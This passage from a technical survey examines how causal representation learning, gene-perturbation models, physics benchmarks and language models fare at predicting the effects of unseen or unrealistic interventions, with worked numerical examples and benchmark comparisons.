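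Occlusion breaks additivity because, where one ball passes in front of the other, the pixel shows only the nearer ball, not the sum of the two. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore removed such images from a version of the data in which the balls could also move sideways. Decoders for scenes with several objects usually handle occlusion with masks, which assign each pixel mostly to one object. These decoders are not additive, so the theorem does not cover them. The training positions must also form a connected region. If they fall into two separate regions, the model can use its first variable for the left ball in one region and for the right ball in the other.

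In principle, additive decoders can produce combinations that never occur in nature, because the theorem covers them. But the earlier example of a shark in a field does not quite fit the theorem, because the shark hides some of the grass and "which animal" is a discrete variable, whereas the theorem requires continuous ones. Some new combinations may not make sense. If we put two solid balls in the same place, an additive decoder just adds their brightness. The decoder also only draws a scene whose latent variables we have already specified. If one ball pushes the other, we need a structural equation to find where the second ball ends up.

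### Changing one part of an image generator

Besserve and colleagues, who made the faces with fluorescent hair, produce unrealistic images more directly, by changing one layer of a trained generator and leaving the others unchanged. The result matches what would happen in the world only if the layers correspond to separate real mechanisms, and a perfect fit to the training images does not guarantee that they do.

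Their toy example is a generator that draws a pair of eyes. The first layer marks where the eyes go, and the second stamps an eye at each mark. In a one-dimensional version, the marks are at positions 0 and 4 and each eye is two pixels wide, so pixels 0, 1, 4 and 5 light up. A generator whose first layer marks positions 0, 1, 4 and 5 and whose second layer stamps a single pixel at each mark produces the same image.

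We double all distances in the first layer to predict what a face with wide-set eyes would look like. In the correct generator, the marks move to 0 and 8, and pixels 0, 1, 8 and 9 light up, so the eyes are further apart but keep their shape. In the other generator, pixels 0, 2, 8 and 10 light up, so each eye splits in two.

For a simple class of such generators, Besserve and colleagues prove that the stretched images are correct only if the learned layers match the true ones almost exactly, up to a scale factor. Because the true layers are unknown, they propose an indirect check. If the layers are independent mechanisms, random changes to the first layer should not, on average, alter a suitably chosen statistical property of the images. The faulty generator violates the idea behind this check because its first layer contains part of the eye's shape, which should belong to the second.

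In their toy examples, ordinary training by gradient descent can produce layers that extrapolate badly, so they recommend enforcing independence during training. The researcher must then choose both the family of changes and the statistical property. The changes must also be reversible, which excludes hard interventions. This seems to me the least secure of the approaches to predicting the outcome of an unseen intervention, since a poor choice of property could lead the researcher to accept the wrong layers.

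### Counterfactuals about single cases

For unit-level counterfactuals, Pawlowski and colleagues use neural networks as the structural equations, which makes abduction, action and prediction feasible for data such as images. Some of these networks are normalising flows, which can be inverted to compute the noise exactly from the observed values. Where inversion is impractical, they use variational inference, in which another network estimates a distribution over the noise.

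In *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe several successors that keep the structural causal model but use other image generators, including diffusion models. One also splits an intervention's effect into direct and indirect parts. Kim and colleagues' own method does not use structural equations, but it predicts interventional distributions, not unit-level counterfactuals.

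In the first section, two models gave different values of Y at X = 4 for the same case. Y := 2X + U gave 9, and a model that flipped the sign of U from X = 2 upwards gave 7. Better generators do not remove this ambiguity, but we can exclude the second model by assuming that the mechanism is monotone, meaning that a larger U gives a larger Y at every X. A case then keeps its rank when X changes. At X = 1, Y has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so our case with Y = 3 is at the 84th percentile. At X = 4, the mean is 8 and the 84th percentile is 9.

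If the mechanism is bijective, each value of U gives a different value of Y for a fixed X, so we can recover the noise exactly once we know the equation. But bijectivity alone does not determine the equation, since both of the models above are bijective. If Y also changes continuously with X and the noise is a single number, the equation cannot switch from +U to −U as X changes, because the coefficient of U would have to pass through zero, where the noise would have no effect and we could not recover it. This argument fails when X has only two values, such as drug and no drug. It also fails for images, which need many noise terms, because a model could gradually rotate these into one another as X changes without altering any interventional distribution.

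*Towards Characterizing Domain Counterfactuals for Invertible Latent Causal Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues that identifies such mechanisms up to an equivalence when the causal graph is known and further conditions hold. Zhou and colleagues ask a narrower question that does not require knowing the graph. They ask what a given sample would have looked like if it had come from another domain, for instance what a scan from Hospital A would have looked like at Hospital B.

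In their model, noise ε passes through a latent causal model f, which differs between the hospitals, and then through a mixing function g, which does not. All of these functions are invertible. To convert a scan x from A to B, we run the model for Hospital A backwards to find the noise, then run the model for Hospital B forwards:

x′ = g(f_B(f_A⁻¹(g⁻¹(x))))

If we build the same invertible relabelling of the latent variables into both f_A and f_B, and undo it in g, it cancels out of this formula. So a model can convert every scan correctly even if it has the wrong latent variables.

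Models that match the distribution of images from each hospital can still pair the scans differently, so Zhou and colleagues assume that only a few latent mechanisms differ between domains. They prove an upper bound on the error that depends on how well the model fits the data and how many mechanisms it allows to change. They also show that one can always reorder the latent variables so that the changed ones come last, which avoids a search through every possible set of changed variables.

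They tested this on images of coloured digits, where the domain is the angle of rotation and converting an image to another domain should not change the digit. According to a separate classifier, their model preserved the digit in 73% of conversions, compared with 60% for a model without the restriction, and both models nearly always produced the right angle. On rendered 3D objects, the restriction raised preservation from 49% to 80% but lowered the share of images that reached the intended domain from 92% to 84%. Allowing too few changes can evidently stop the model from making the requested change.

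Both hospitals contribute training data, so the intervention is not unseen in the sense of counterfactual generalisation. The data don't include scans of the same patient from both hospitals.

### Checking the assumptions before relying on them

Existing data can sometimes show that one of these assumptions is false, but they cannot show that it holds for an untried intervention.

| Assumption | What the training data can reveal | What remains open |
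|---|---|---|
| Latent variables respond linearly to the action | Whether an encoder can give a linear response over the tested actions | Whether the response stays linear beyond them |
| Two interventions share no factor | Nothing, if nobody has ever combined them | Whether they interact |
| An image is a sum of its objects | Whether an additive decoder can reconstruct the training images | Whether objects interact in unseen combinations |
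| Few mechanisms differ between domains | Whether a model with few changes fits every domain | Whether another such model fits equally well |
| The mechanism is monotone | Occasionally, that it is not | Usually, whether it is |

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues rightly say that their factor models have the advantage of leading to directly testable claims, but the test may need an extra experiment. In their example with three genes, the laboratory has datasets for six of the eight combinations, and the factorisation would fit any six datasets with the same support perfectly. Switching off genes 1 and 3 together would provide a test, because the model predicts the result. If the prediction fails, the factorisation is wrong. If it succeeds, genes 1 and 3 do not interact while gene 2 is on, but they might still interact when gene 2 is off, as it is in the triple knockout.

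A laboratory can similarly check the linearity assumption by training on low doses and predicting the results of the highest dose it has tested. If the prediction is accurate, a prediction for a slightly higher dose is more likely to be reliable, though the drug's effect may still level off with no sign of this at the tested doses. For additive decoders, one can hold out some arrangements of the balls, but if a shadow appears only when both balls are high, testing other arrangements will not reveal it.

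Monotonicity is the hardest assumption to check. If fewer patients recover with a drug than without it, the drug must harm somebody, so the assumption that it never does is false. But if equal numbers recover, the assumption may or may not hold, as in the earlier trial, which fits both Y := U and Y := X xor U. For a continuous outcome such as blood pressure, this partial check is unavailable, because a monotone mechanism can link any two distributions. A doctor who assumes that each patient would keep the same rank under a different treatment must justify this from knowledge of the disease.

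## How well do models built for causal prediction do on new interventions?

Researchers mostly test causal representation learning on data they simulated to satisfy their own method's assumptions, as in most of the experiments in the previous two sections. These tests confirm that the mathematics works, but they provide little evidence of how well a method will perform on data from real cameras or cells.

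### Finding known causes in a light tunnel

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a physical experiment. The apparatus is a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters between them. The experimenter sets five values, which are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angle of each filter. The camera photographs the light that gets through, and sensors record its intensity, the filter angles and the lamp's electric current.

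The five settings are the latent causal variables, and the tunnel is the mixing function. The experimenter chose the settings, so we know their true values. The task should also be fairly easy, because different settings give different images and an ordinary network trained on labelled images can recover all five settings reliably.

The causal relations between the settings are artificial because a computer draws the settings from a structural causal model that suits the method. The experiment therefore tests only whether the method can handle a real mixing function.

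The first method learns from several datasets, each from a different intervention. It received 60,000 images from six datasets. The average correlation between its learned variables and the true settings was 0.285, where 1 would be perfect. Its causal graphs differed from the true one by 7.6 edges on average, and five runs with different random starting points gave very different graphs.

Gamella and colleagues then replaced the tunnel with a simulator that produces similar images without noise. The correlation rose to 0.891, and the graph was off by only two edges. The method assumes a mixing function with no randomness, but the real lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors add errors. The method has to detect what each intervention changed, and noise may hide those changes.

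The second method compares different measurements of the same scene and extracts what they have in common. It recovered the lamp's colour settings from the images and the light sensors. But it failed to recover a filter's angle from the images and that filter's angle sensor, even though the sensor measures the angle almost exactly. The part of the model that processed the sensor readings had learned to extract the angle, but the part that processed the images had not.

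The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences of images and the target of the intervention at each step. On average, the variables it assigned to a setting explained only 9% of that setting's variation. They explained 12% with the noise-free simulator, so noise was not the main problem.

Failures like these can come from false assumptions or from training that never finds the right solution. Gamella and colleagues blame a false assumption for the first method's failure, because it did well once they removed the noise. They could not tell which cause made the other methods fail, and they accept that a different network or more data might have helped. They had run checks on synthetic data with the original papers' settings, which makes a simple programming error less likely.

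Three methods tested on one apparatus are a small sample. The failures are still informative, because a general method for finding causal variables should work on a system as simple as a lamp and two filters. Gamella and colleagues conclude that making existing methods work reliably matters as much as proving new theorems.

None of this directly measures how well the methods would predict unseen interventions. Suppose an encoder perfectly recovers the angles of two polarising filters, but its training images only include filters up to 30 degrees apart. Over that range, turning one filter dims the light to about 75% of its maximum. A model that extends this trend in a straight line predicts 25% at 90 degrees, where the filters actually block nearly all the light.

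Conversely, the model in the previous section that had learned U₁ + U₂ in place of U₂ still predicted the joint effect of two interventions correctly. So a low score in the light tunnel is a bad sign for a method, but it doesn't prove that the method's predictions about interventions would be wrong.

### Predicting the effects of switching off a gene

Gene experiments directly test predictions about new interventions. A laboratory can switch off or activate hundreds of genes, usually one or two per cell, and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. Researchers train models on some of these perturbations and test them on the rest, which are entirely new to the models.

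Biologists designed these models to predict interventions, but mostly without relying on identifiability theorems. GEARS, for example, uses a graph of known relations between genes to predict the effects of perturbing a gene that nobody has perturbed before. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* tested it on two screens of more than 170,000 cells each, with 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations. GEARS predicted the effects of perturbing held-out genes better than an earlier neural network called CPA, a model that spread the effect of a perturbation linearly along an inferred gene network, and a baseline that assumed no change.

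Comparisons with stronger baselines have been much less favourable. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with deliberately simple ones. Five were foundation models, which are large networks first trained on general data from very many cells. None of the seven beat the simple baselines at predicting the effects of single or double perturbations. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report that a simple baseline outperforms the best deep learning models.

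*Systema*, a framework for evaluating such predictions, uses two baselines that only take averages. The "perturbed mean" is the average gene activity across all perturbed cells, used as the prediction for every new gene. The "matching mean" predicts the result of perturbing a pair of genes by averaging the results of perturbing each one alone.

In the earlier example, a culture grew by 6 units without gene A and by 7 without gene B. The matching mean for the double knockout is 6.5, which implies less damage than switching off gene A alone. If nobody had switched off gene B, the method would use the perturbed mean in place of the 7. *Systema* found that these simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and the foundation model scGPT across ten datasets from five cell lines and three technologies, even though few biologists would defend averaging as a theory of how genes interact.

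The linear baseline of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues is slightly more elaborate. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, which adopts it as a comparison for a newer model, gives the formula:

X ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

X is a table of every gene's activity after every perturbation. G describes each measured gene with a few numbers, P does the same for each perturbation, and b is an offset. Training fits only the weights W and the offset. With one number per gene and per perturbation, and no offset, the prediction is w × g × p. If a perturbation with p = 1 gives a gene with g = 2 an activity of 3, then w = 1.5, and the model predicts an activity of 6 for the same gene under a new perturbation with p = 2. The model can predict the effect of perturbing a gene that nobody has perturbed before, as long as its p is available.

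### Why averages do so well

One likely reason is that many perturbations have similar effects. Suppose every knockout in a screen lowers the activity of a particular gene by about 10 units, perhaps because the procedure stresses the cells. Each knockout's own effect adds or subtracts 1 unit, so half the results are −9 and half are −11.

A baseline that predicts no change has an average squared error of (81 + 121)/2 = 101. Predicting −10 every time reduces this to 1, a 99% reduction, even though the prediction is the same whichever gene the laboratory switched off. A deep model could beat the no-change baseline just by learning the average change, so GEARS beating it was weak evidence that GEARS had learned anything about individual genes. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* still includes the no-change baseline, but adds harder comparisons, such as a standard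 regression that receives written descriptions of each gene.

A model can have a higher average error than the constant prediction and still be more useful for choosing experiments. Suppose we change the example slightly, so that a model predicts −7 where the truth is −9, and −13 where the truth is −11. Its average squared error is 4, four times that of the constant prediction. But unlike the constant prediction, it correctly separates the knockouts with the larger effect from those with the smaller one, which a laboratory may need to know when choosing its next experiment.

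Much of the current disagreement is about this choice of metric. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that many benchmarks have favoured simple linear baselines, while several newer ones use metrics on which foundation models do better. It considers the question open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use. That seems right, though researchers should choose the metric before they see the scores. A high score over all genes, such as the R² of 0.98 in the previous section, means little until we know what an average would have scored on the same cells.

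Some foundation models may also predict interventions poorly for a causal reason. According to the same review, people have used them to predict the effect of a knockout by setting a gene's activity to zero in the input and reading the predicted activity of the others. If the network has trained only on undisturbed cells, this confuses observing that a gene is silent with intervening to silence it. For example, suppose a gene is active only in muscle cells. A cell in which that gene is silent is probably not a muscle cell, so the network may predict that other muscle genes are silent too. But a muscle cell that has lost one gene may still be a muscle cell. Fine-tuning the network on real perturbations should reduce the problem, at least for genes like those in the screen.

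*A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* compares how well methods predict the response of a new group of cells to a familiar stimulus, using four datasets. The results are further evidence that deep models struggle to beat simple methods, but they concern transportability rather than prediction for unseen interventions.

### Predicting how objects move

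*CoPhy* introduced the task of watching one scene of moving objects and predicting how an altered version ends. Its dataset contains about 300,000 simulated experiments with falling towers of blocks, bouncing balls and collisions. The alteration moves an object or, in the tower and ball experiments, may remove one. Masses and friction are invisible but stay the same in both versions. The training data include the true outcome of the altered scene, so the model does not face the usual ambiguity about what would have happened in an individual case.

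The benchmark's own model, CoPhyNet, estimates the hidden properties from the first scene and uses them to predict the outcome of the altered scene. The table compares its errors with those from repeating the first outcome and those of the better of two ordinary forecasting models, which see only the altered scene. Lower is better, and the rows have different scales.

| Test | Repeat the first outcome | Ordinary forecasting | CoPhyNet |
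|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of three blocks, as in training | 0.601 | 0.318 | 0.294 |
| Towers of four blocks after training on three | 0.846 | 0.523 | 0.482 |
| Six balls after training on four | 2.488 | 4.661 | 1.899 |
| Moving cylinders after training on moving spheres | 0.481 | 0.710 | 0.220 |

With balls and collisions, repeating the first outcome already beats ordinary forecasting, so much of the advantage comes simply from having seen that outcome. With towers, CoPhyNet's advantage is under 10%. In *CoPhy*, 100 people also clicked where they thought the blocks would end up. Their average error was about 55 pixels, compared with 28 for CoPhyNet and 33 for assuming that no block moves, so a model can beat people here without predicting any movement.

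*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) extends existing models of physical dynamics with a module that arranges their latent variables in a causal graph. Training the module also uses true simulator states where they are available. In the tests, the simulator shifts a variable, such as the position of one of three bodies that attract one another, and computes what happens next. The model must then pick the true result from a set of candidates.

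The module raised the share of correct first choices from 11.0% to 41.0% in one of the three-body tests, and from 12.4% to 23.7% on average across all eight models in that environment. But across all 32 combinations of model and environment, it improved the score in 21, lowered it in 10 and left one unchanged. Ding and colleagues used a single random seed for each comparison, so the smaller differences may be noise. The module also caused some large losses, such as cutting one chemistry model's accuracy at ordinary forecasting ten steps ahead from 78% to 25%.

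The model ranked the correct candidate first in 41.0% of cases, but a coin toss between its top two candidates would have done slightly better. Ding and colleagues also report the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct candidate, which was 0.689 for this model. First places contribute 0.41 to that figure. The other 59% of cases contribute 0.279, an average of about 0.47 per case. Second place counts as 0.5, so when the correct candidate was not first, it was nearly always second.

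It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the causal graph. In a separate three-body experiment, the original model scored 11.5% and the full system 31.0%. A version with the new training procedure but without the causal module scored 27.7%, achieving more than four-fifths of the improvement. In the main comparison, what appears to be the same combination of model and module scored only 15.0%, so the training settings evidently matter a great deal.

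### Reusing an observed surprise

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) needs neither a causal graph nor examples of altered outcomes. It starts with an ordinary model that predicts the average result of an action. After an action a leads to an outcome y, the prediction for another action a′ in the same event is

ŷ(a′) = y + μ(a′) − μ(a),

where μ is the ordinary model's prediction. The difference between y and μ(a) is the surprise, and the method assumes that the other action would have met the same surprise. In the first section's example, we observed Y = 3 at X = 1, and the average outcomes at X = 1 and X = 4 were 2 and 8. The formula gives 3 + 8 − 2 = 9, the same answer as abduction. It would be wrong if the true equation flipped the sign of the noise, and ordinary training data cannot rule that out.

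The assumption is reasonable for many physical systems over short periods. A current that pushes a boat three metres south will push it about as far south if the boat takes a slightly different heading. The tests used rendered simulators, including a robotic hand, a ball on a string and an underwater vehicle, each with a hidden disturbance. The underlying models were joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict a compact description of the next image instead of its pixels.

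On four simulators, the ordinary models explained 38–46% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes. Adding the surprise raised this to 86–96%, using a readout trained on labelled physical quantities. Even a predictor given the simulator's equations and full state, but not the disturbance, explained only about 50%. Reaching 90–94% on the underwater vehicle took sixteen times as much data.

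The method fails when its assumption is false. Suppose a worn motor delivers only half of each command, while the ordinary model predicts full power. A command of 10 moves the robot 5 units. A command of 20 would move it 10 units, but the formula gives 5 + 20 − 10 = 15. When the robotic hand had this type of fault, the correction reduced the explained variation from about 41% to 11% or less. The method also failed when a robot might or might not touch the block it was pushing, even when the average outcomes were known exactly. *Counterfactual World Models* predicted both failures from its theory, which is good evidence that the theory identifies the right condition. However, a user cannot confirm that the condition holds from ordinary data alone.

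### How new were the test interventions?

| Experiment | What was new in the test | What training already covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gene screens | The gene, or the pair of genes | Other perturbations of the same kind |
| *CoPhy* | The scene, and sometimes the number or type of objects | Moving and removing objects |
| Ding and colleagues | A shift in a variable such as position | Unclear, since they do not give the training range |
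| *Counterfactual World Models* | A second action in the same event | The full range of actions |

The models in this table do best at predicting unit-level counterfactuals under familiar kinds of intervention. Such predictions belong to the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, but a model can make them without being able to handle an intervention outside its training range. The gene screens include real interventions outside that range, and on these the specialised models have not yet shown a clear advantage over averages and linear formulas.

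The clearest success beyond the training range is still the simulation in the previous section, where a method trained on actions between −1 and 1 predicted the outcomes of actions down to −3. The simulated data were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions. I know of no comparable result using raw images of a real system, and researchers have studied unrealistic interventions even less.

Neither gap would be hard to start filling. Gamella and colleagues could train a model on images from the light tunnel with the filters at most 30 degrees apart, then test its predictions of what the camera will record when they are at right angles. The simulator behind *CoPhy* already varies the sideways pull of gravity. Researchers could also point gravity upwards, to test whether a model trained only on towers falling down can predict how the blocks would move.

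## Can language, image and video models predict unseen or unrealistic interventions?

Each specialised model in the previous section was trained on one kind of system, such as cells or falling blocks. General-purpose models are trained on much of the text, pictures and video on the internet, including physics textbooks, science fiction and footage of astronauts on the Moon. This variety may help them with interventions that specialised models could not handle. But it makes it hard to know which interventions are unseen, and few people outside the company that trained a model can search its training data to check.

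Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on data they control. Others test large models on questions that are unlikely to be on the internet, such as questions about randomly generated programs.

### Prompts that break a rule

An earlier section described a small Transformer that learned a language of a's and b's and then had to continue sentences the language does not allow. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended this experiment to six artificial languages and five kinds of network. Each language has two rules, and the prompt breaks one of them to test whether the finished sentence obeys the other. Such a prompt has probability zero in training, so it is like the result of an unrealistic intervention on a sentence.

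The table gives results for four of the languages. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

| Language | Rule that the network could still obey | Chance | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 66% | 38% |
| a's, then b's, then c's, equally many of each | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 19% | 7% |
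| Nested round and square brackets | Square brackets nest correctly | 13% | 98% | 54% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 7% | 100% |

The Transformer was better at matching and nesting, while the LSTM was better at telling even numbers from odd ones. In the last row, the Transformer also failed on most prompts that broke no rule, so a failure to extrapolate does not fully explain its low score there. The figures somewhat overstate how well all the networks performed, because Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy each one reached.

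They attribute the successes to a preference for simple rules. During training on the first language, the Transformer first learned the easier rule, to put a's before b's, and later learned to match their numbers. They also describe an ideal learner that considers all the rules that fit the training data and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer could run it, but it is a useful standard for judging whether a continuation is sensible. A preference for simplicity helps only if the true rule is simple, as with the functions f and g earlier.

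### Reusing the noise from an earlier example

Later experiments test more explicitly causal calculations. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small networks to compute unit-level counterfactuals from examples in a prompt. Each prompt lists pairs of numbers (X, Y) that follow Y := βX + U, with a separate noise term U for each pair. The prompt then identifies one pair and gives a new value of X, and the network has to predict what Y would have been for that pair.

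Suppose the estimate of β from the pairs is 2, and the prompt specifies the pair X = 1, Y = 3. If X had been 4, Y would have been 3 + 2 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 9, as in the first section. The network has to estimate β from all the pairs but the noise from only the specified pair. It cannot memorise β, because β changes from prompt to prompt.

A 12-layer Transformer modelled on GPT-2 learned the task, as did three older kinds of network. The Transformer was the most accurate and needed the fewest pairs. Miller and colleagues also trained a version without attention, the mechanism that lets a Transformer copy information from earlier in its prompt. That version did no better than predicting the average every time. Spreading the same number of attention heads over more layers reduced the error. So did training on a wider variety of rules, even when the test rules came from a different distribution.

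In a harder test, the prompt shows the history of a population of predators and their prey, and the network has to write an alternative history with different starting population sizes but the same random shocks. In one example, the prey population ranged from 0 to 2.6 in the observed history, and the network correctly kept it between 1.05 and 1.15 in the alternative one.

Every sequence these networks were trained on ended with the correct counterfactual answer, which real records don't contain. If the noise in the training sequences had changed sign at X = 2, the same Transformer would presumably have learned to answer 7. The experiment is good evidence that a Transformer can do the calculation, but not that training on ordinary text teaches one to do it. Miller and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

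### Counterfactual questions about programs

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests large language models on similar questions using short computer programs. For example, a function might add two whole numbers, x and r, if r is below 5 and multiply them otherwise. The model can read the code but cannot see r, which lies between 2 and 8. Given that the function returned 23 when x was 20, the model must work out what it would have returned if x had been 16.

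Multiplying 20 by 5 or more gives at least 100, so the function must have added, and r must be 3. The answer is 16 + 3 = 19. An interventional version of the question gives r = 3, so the model only has to run the function with the new x.

Some of the programs return only a remainder, so several values of r can fit the same output. If our function returned the remainder after division by 7, an output of 2 could come from r = 3 (since 20 + 3 = 23) or from r = 5 (since 20 × 5 = 100). With x = 16, r = 3 would give 5 and r = 5 would give 3, and a fully correct answer has to include both. This is the right way to score a counterfactual that isn't fully determined, because a benchmark that accepts only one answer would miss the ambiguity.

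The table shows how often three models from 2024 and 2025 gave exactly the right set of answers.

| Type of program | GPT-4o | Claude-4-Sonnet | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with if-else branches | 26% | 61% | 76% |
| Longer, with nested branches | 33% | 59% | 90% |
| Three hidden numbers | 42% | 59% | 42% |
| While loops | 4% | 47% | 74% |

Hiding r reduced the accuracy of Claude-4-Sonnet and o4-mini by 25–40%. Newer models have replaced the models tested, so these scores don't show what language models can do now. Comparing the two versions of each question is still useful because it separates the difficulty of abduction from the difficulty of running the code.

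Vashishtha and colleagues also trained small models on the short if-else programs and tested them on the other types. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised its accuracy on short programs from 14% to 59%, but its accuracy on while loops fell from 3% to 2%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, raised accuracy to 68% on short programs and 8% on while loops, and the improvement transferred to word problems in ordinary English. Reinforcement learning therefore improved generalisation, but the model still got about 92% of the while loops wrong, so it had not learned a general method.

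Vashishtha and colleagues list trying every possible value of the hidden number among the models' reasoning failures. That seems too harsh for a function like ours, where the hidden number has only seven possible values and checking each one is a correct way to do abduction. Doing this in words is tedious, but a model that can run code could do it with a short loop. A low score without tools may therefore reflect the difficulty of the arithmetic more than a failure to understand the question.

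In all of these questions, the code also supplies the structural equations. The language model has to reason with a causal model it is given, whereas a biologist predicting the effect of a new knockout also has to learn the mechanism.

### Undoing an intervention

Writing counterfactual questions with reliable answers takes a lot of work outside areas such as programming. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a test that does not need the answers, which they call double counterfactual consistency. It has three steps:

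1. The model answers an ordinary question. For example, three notebooks at $2 each cost $6.
2. The model changes something in the question and answers again. If each notebook had cost $5, the total would have been $15.
3. The model reverses the change and answers a third time. The total should be $6 again.

The model counts as consistent if its first and third answers match, even if both are wrong. Lin and colleagues tested six fairly small open models from the Llama 3, Phi and Qwen3 families. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, most of the models were correct more often than they were consistent. The reverse was generally true on questions about short programs.

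Lin and colleagues take the GSM8K result as a sign that the models have memorised solutions. This is plausible, since GSM8K is old and widely available. But passing the test also requires a model to invent a change, state it and undo it, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. In some of the failures they examined, the model did not undo the change properly, which could happen without any memorisation.

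Passing is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the test doesn't check the second answer. A model that outputs $6, then $1,000, then $6 passes. A model may also learn to copy its first answer, which is still in its context when it generates the third. Lin and colleagues observed this when they used consistency as a training reward for too long, and they suggest stopping training early or running the steps separately.

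Lin and colleagues had models try again until their answers were consistent, which took about four attempts on average. This improved accuracy on maths problems with an added condition. On altered programs, it improved the Llama models' accuracy but reduced that of the other models.

Some counterfactual questions have no correct answer. Lin and colleagues illustrate this difficulty for language models with "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" By definition, 6 is not prime, so this is an incoherent intervention in the sense of the second section. One could keep the definition of "prime" and answer no, or keep the arithmetic and answer yes.

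Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, use a better-defined question about divisibility. They ask whether a number would have been divisible by six if it had also had three as a prime factor, with its other prime factors unchanged. For 4, the change gives 12, so the answer is yes. Phi-3 Mini, a small model, made many more errors on this question than when asked whether the original number was divisible by six.

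Hüyük and colleagues also studied how training on some causal relations carries over to others. Suppose A affects B, which affects C. Training a model on questions about A's effect on B and B's effect on C helped it answer questions about A's effect on C. Training it on A's effect on C and one of the two links helped much less with the other link. So a language model may be able to combine familiar effects but still be poor at working backwards from an overall effect to the links behind it.

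### Frontier language models in 2026

*The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) evaluates six frontier models on What-IfBench, an open-ended benchmark that requires them to trace the consequences of a changed premise over a long chain of events. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11.

The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where, the paper suggests, more stable mechanisms govern the consequences. Another possible explanation is that textbooks and popular articles already describe what would happen if the Earth stopped rotating or all the bees died. A model that repeats such an article has not predicted the outcome of an unseen intervention, even though the intervention has never happened. To separate the two explanations, researchers could change the details until no published answer fits, for example by slowing the Earth to a 31-hour day.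 A model that relies on the mechanism should still do well.

Describing a consequence is also much easier than predicting an interventional distribution. Almost any language model can generate text saying that doubling a price will reduce sales, but the shop in the first section needs to know whether it will lose a tenth of its customers or half, and how sure it can be. A fluent essay about price sensitivity can score well for quality without providing either answer.

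Tests with short answers are easier to score, but they also have problems. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026) reports results for 1,200 questions per model from CounterBench, a set of yes-or-no counterfactual questions. With a prompt that asked for a one-word answer, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 49.3% of the time, or 52.1% with a medium amount of reasoning. GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several years older, scored 48.6%. All three scores are close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

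A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. Nobody thinks that a random forest reasons about counterfactuals, so the questions must contain superficial patterns that predict many of the answers. The two fine-tuned open models scored 63.0% and 71.5%, and may have learned the same patterns. A high score on the benchmark is therefore poor evidence of causal reasoning.

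The low scores are also hard to interpret. Surprisingly, several years of progress made no difference to scores on short logical questions, even when the models had time to reason. The models may be unable to answer the questions, but the questions could also be ambiguous or have unreliable reference answers, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, look for where models go wrong by dividing the task into four stages: identifying the variables, drawing the causal graph, identifying the intervention and working out the result. In one of their examples, an online shop recommends a product, and the customer spends more time on the page and then buys it. The recommendation is the exposure, and the time spent is the mediator, which carries part of the recommendation's effect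 on the purchase.

For the first stage, they use an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added items. On one set of text questions, GPT-5 scored 92.3 for exposures and 87.4 for mediators. On questions about counting objects in images, it scored 74.7 and 69.6. Mistakes at this stage could cause errors in every later stage, since a model that overlooks a mediator cannot work out how that mediator changes. However, the variables counted as correct come from annotations by Yang and colleagues, and reasonable people might choose different ones. For example, a recommendation could also work by making the customer trust the shop.

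### From words to pictures

Many systems that produce counterfactual images now use a language model to predict the consequences of an intervention and a separate model to generate the image. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (Komanduri and Wu, 2026) uses Qwen3-VL, which accepts images and text, for the first task and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for the second.

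Suppose the original picture shows a dry street in sunshine, and the intervention is to make it rain. Qwen3-VL lists the picture's main features and draws a causal graph with an arrow from the weather to the road. It then changes "dry road" to "wet road" but leaves the buildings unchanged. To keep the rest of the scene the same, the method runs the image generator backwards to recover the noise that would produce the original picture. It then generates a new picture from that noise, concentrating the changes on the areas showing the road and the weather.

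This follows the three steps of abduction, action and prediction, but the noise in an image generator differs from the noise terms in a structural causal model of the street. Recovering the generator's noise may preserve the shape of a window without showing whether this particular road drains well enough to stay dry. Komanduri and Wu accept that they cannot make the image generator follow structural equations, and rely instead on a conjecture that large models learn causal facts but not physical mechanisms.

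The system also returns one list of consequences for each intervention, which may be enough for a convincing picture but does not give an interventional distribution. If rain left a fifth of such roads dry because of trees or tunnels, a system that always draws a wet road would get the distribution wrong even though every picture looked right.

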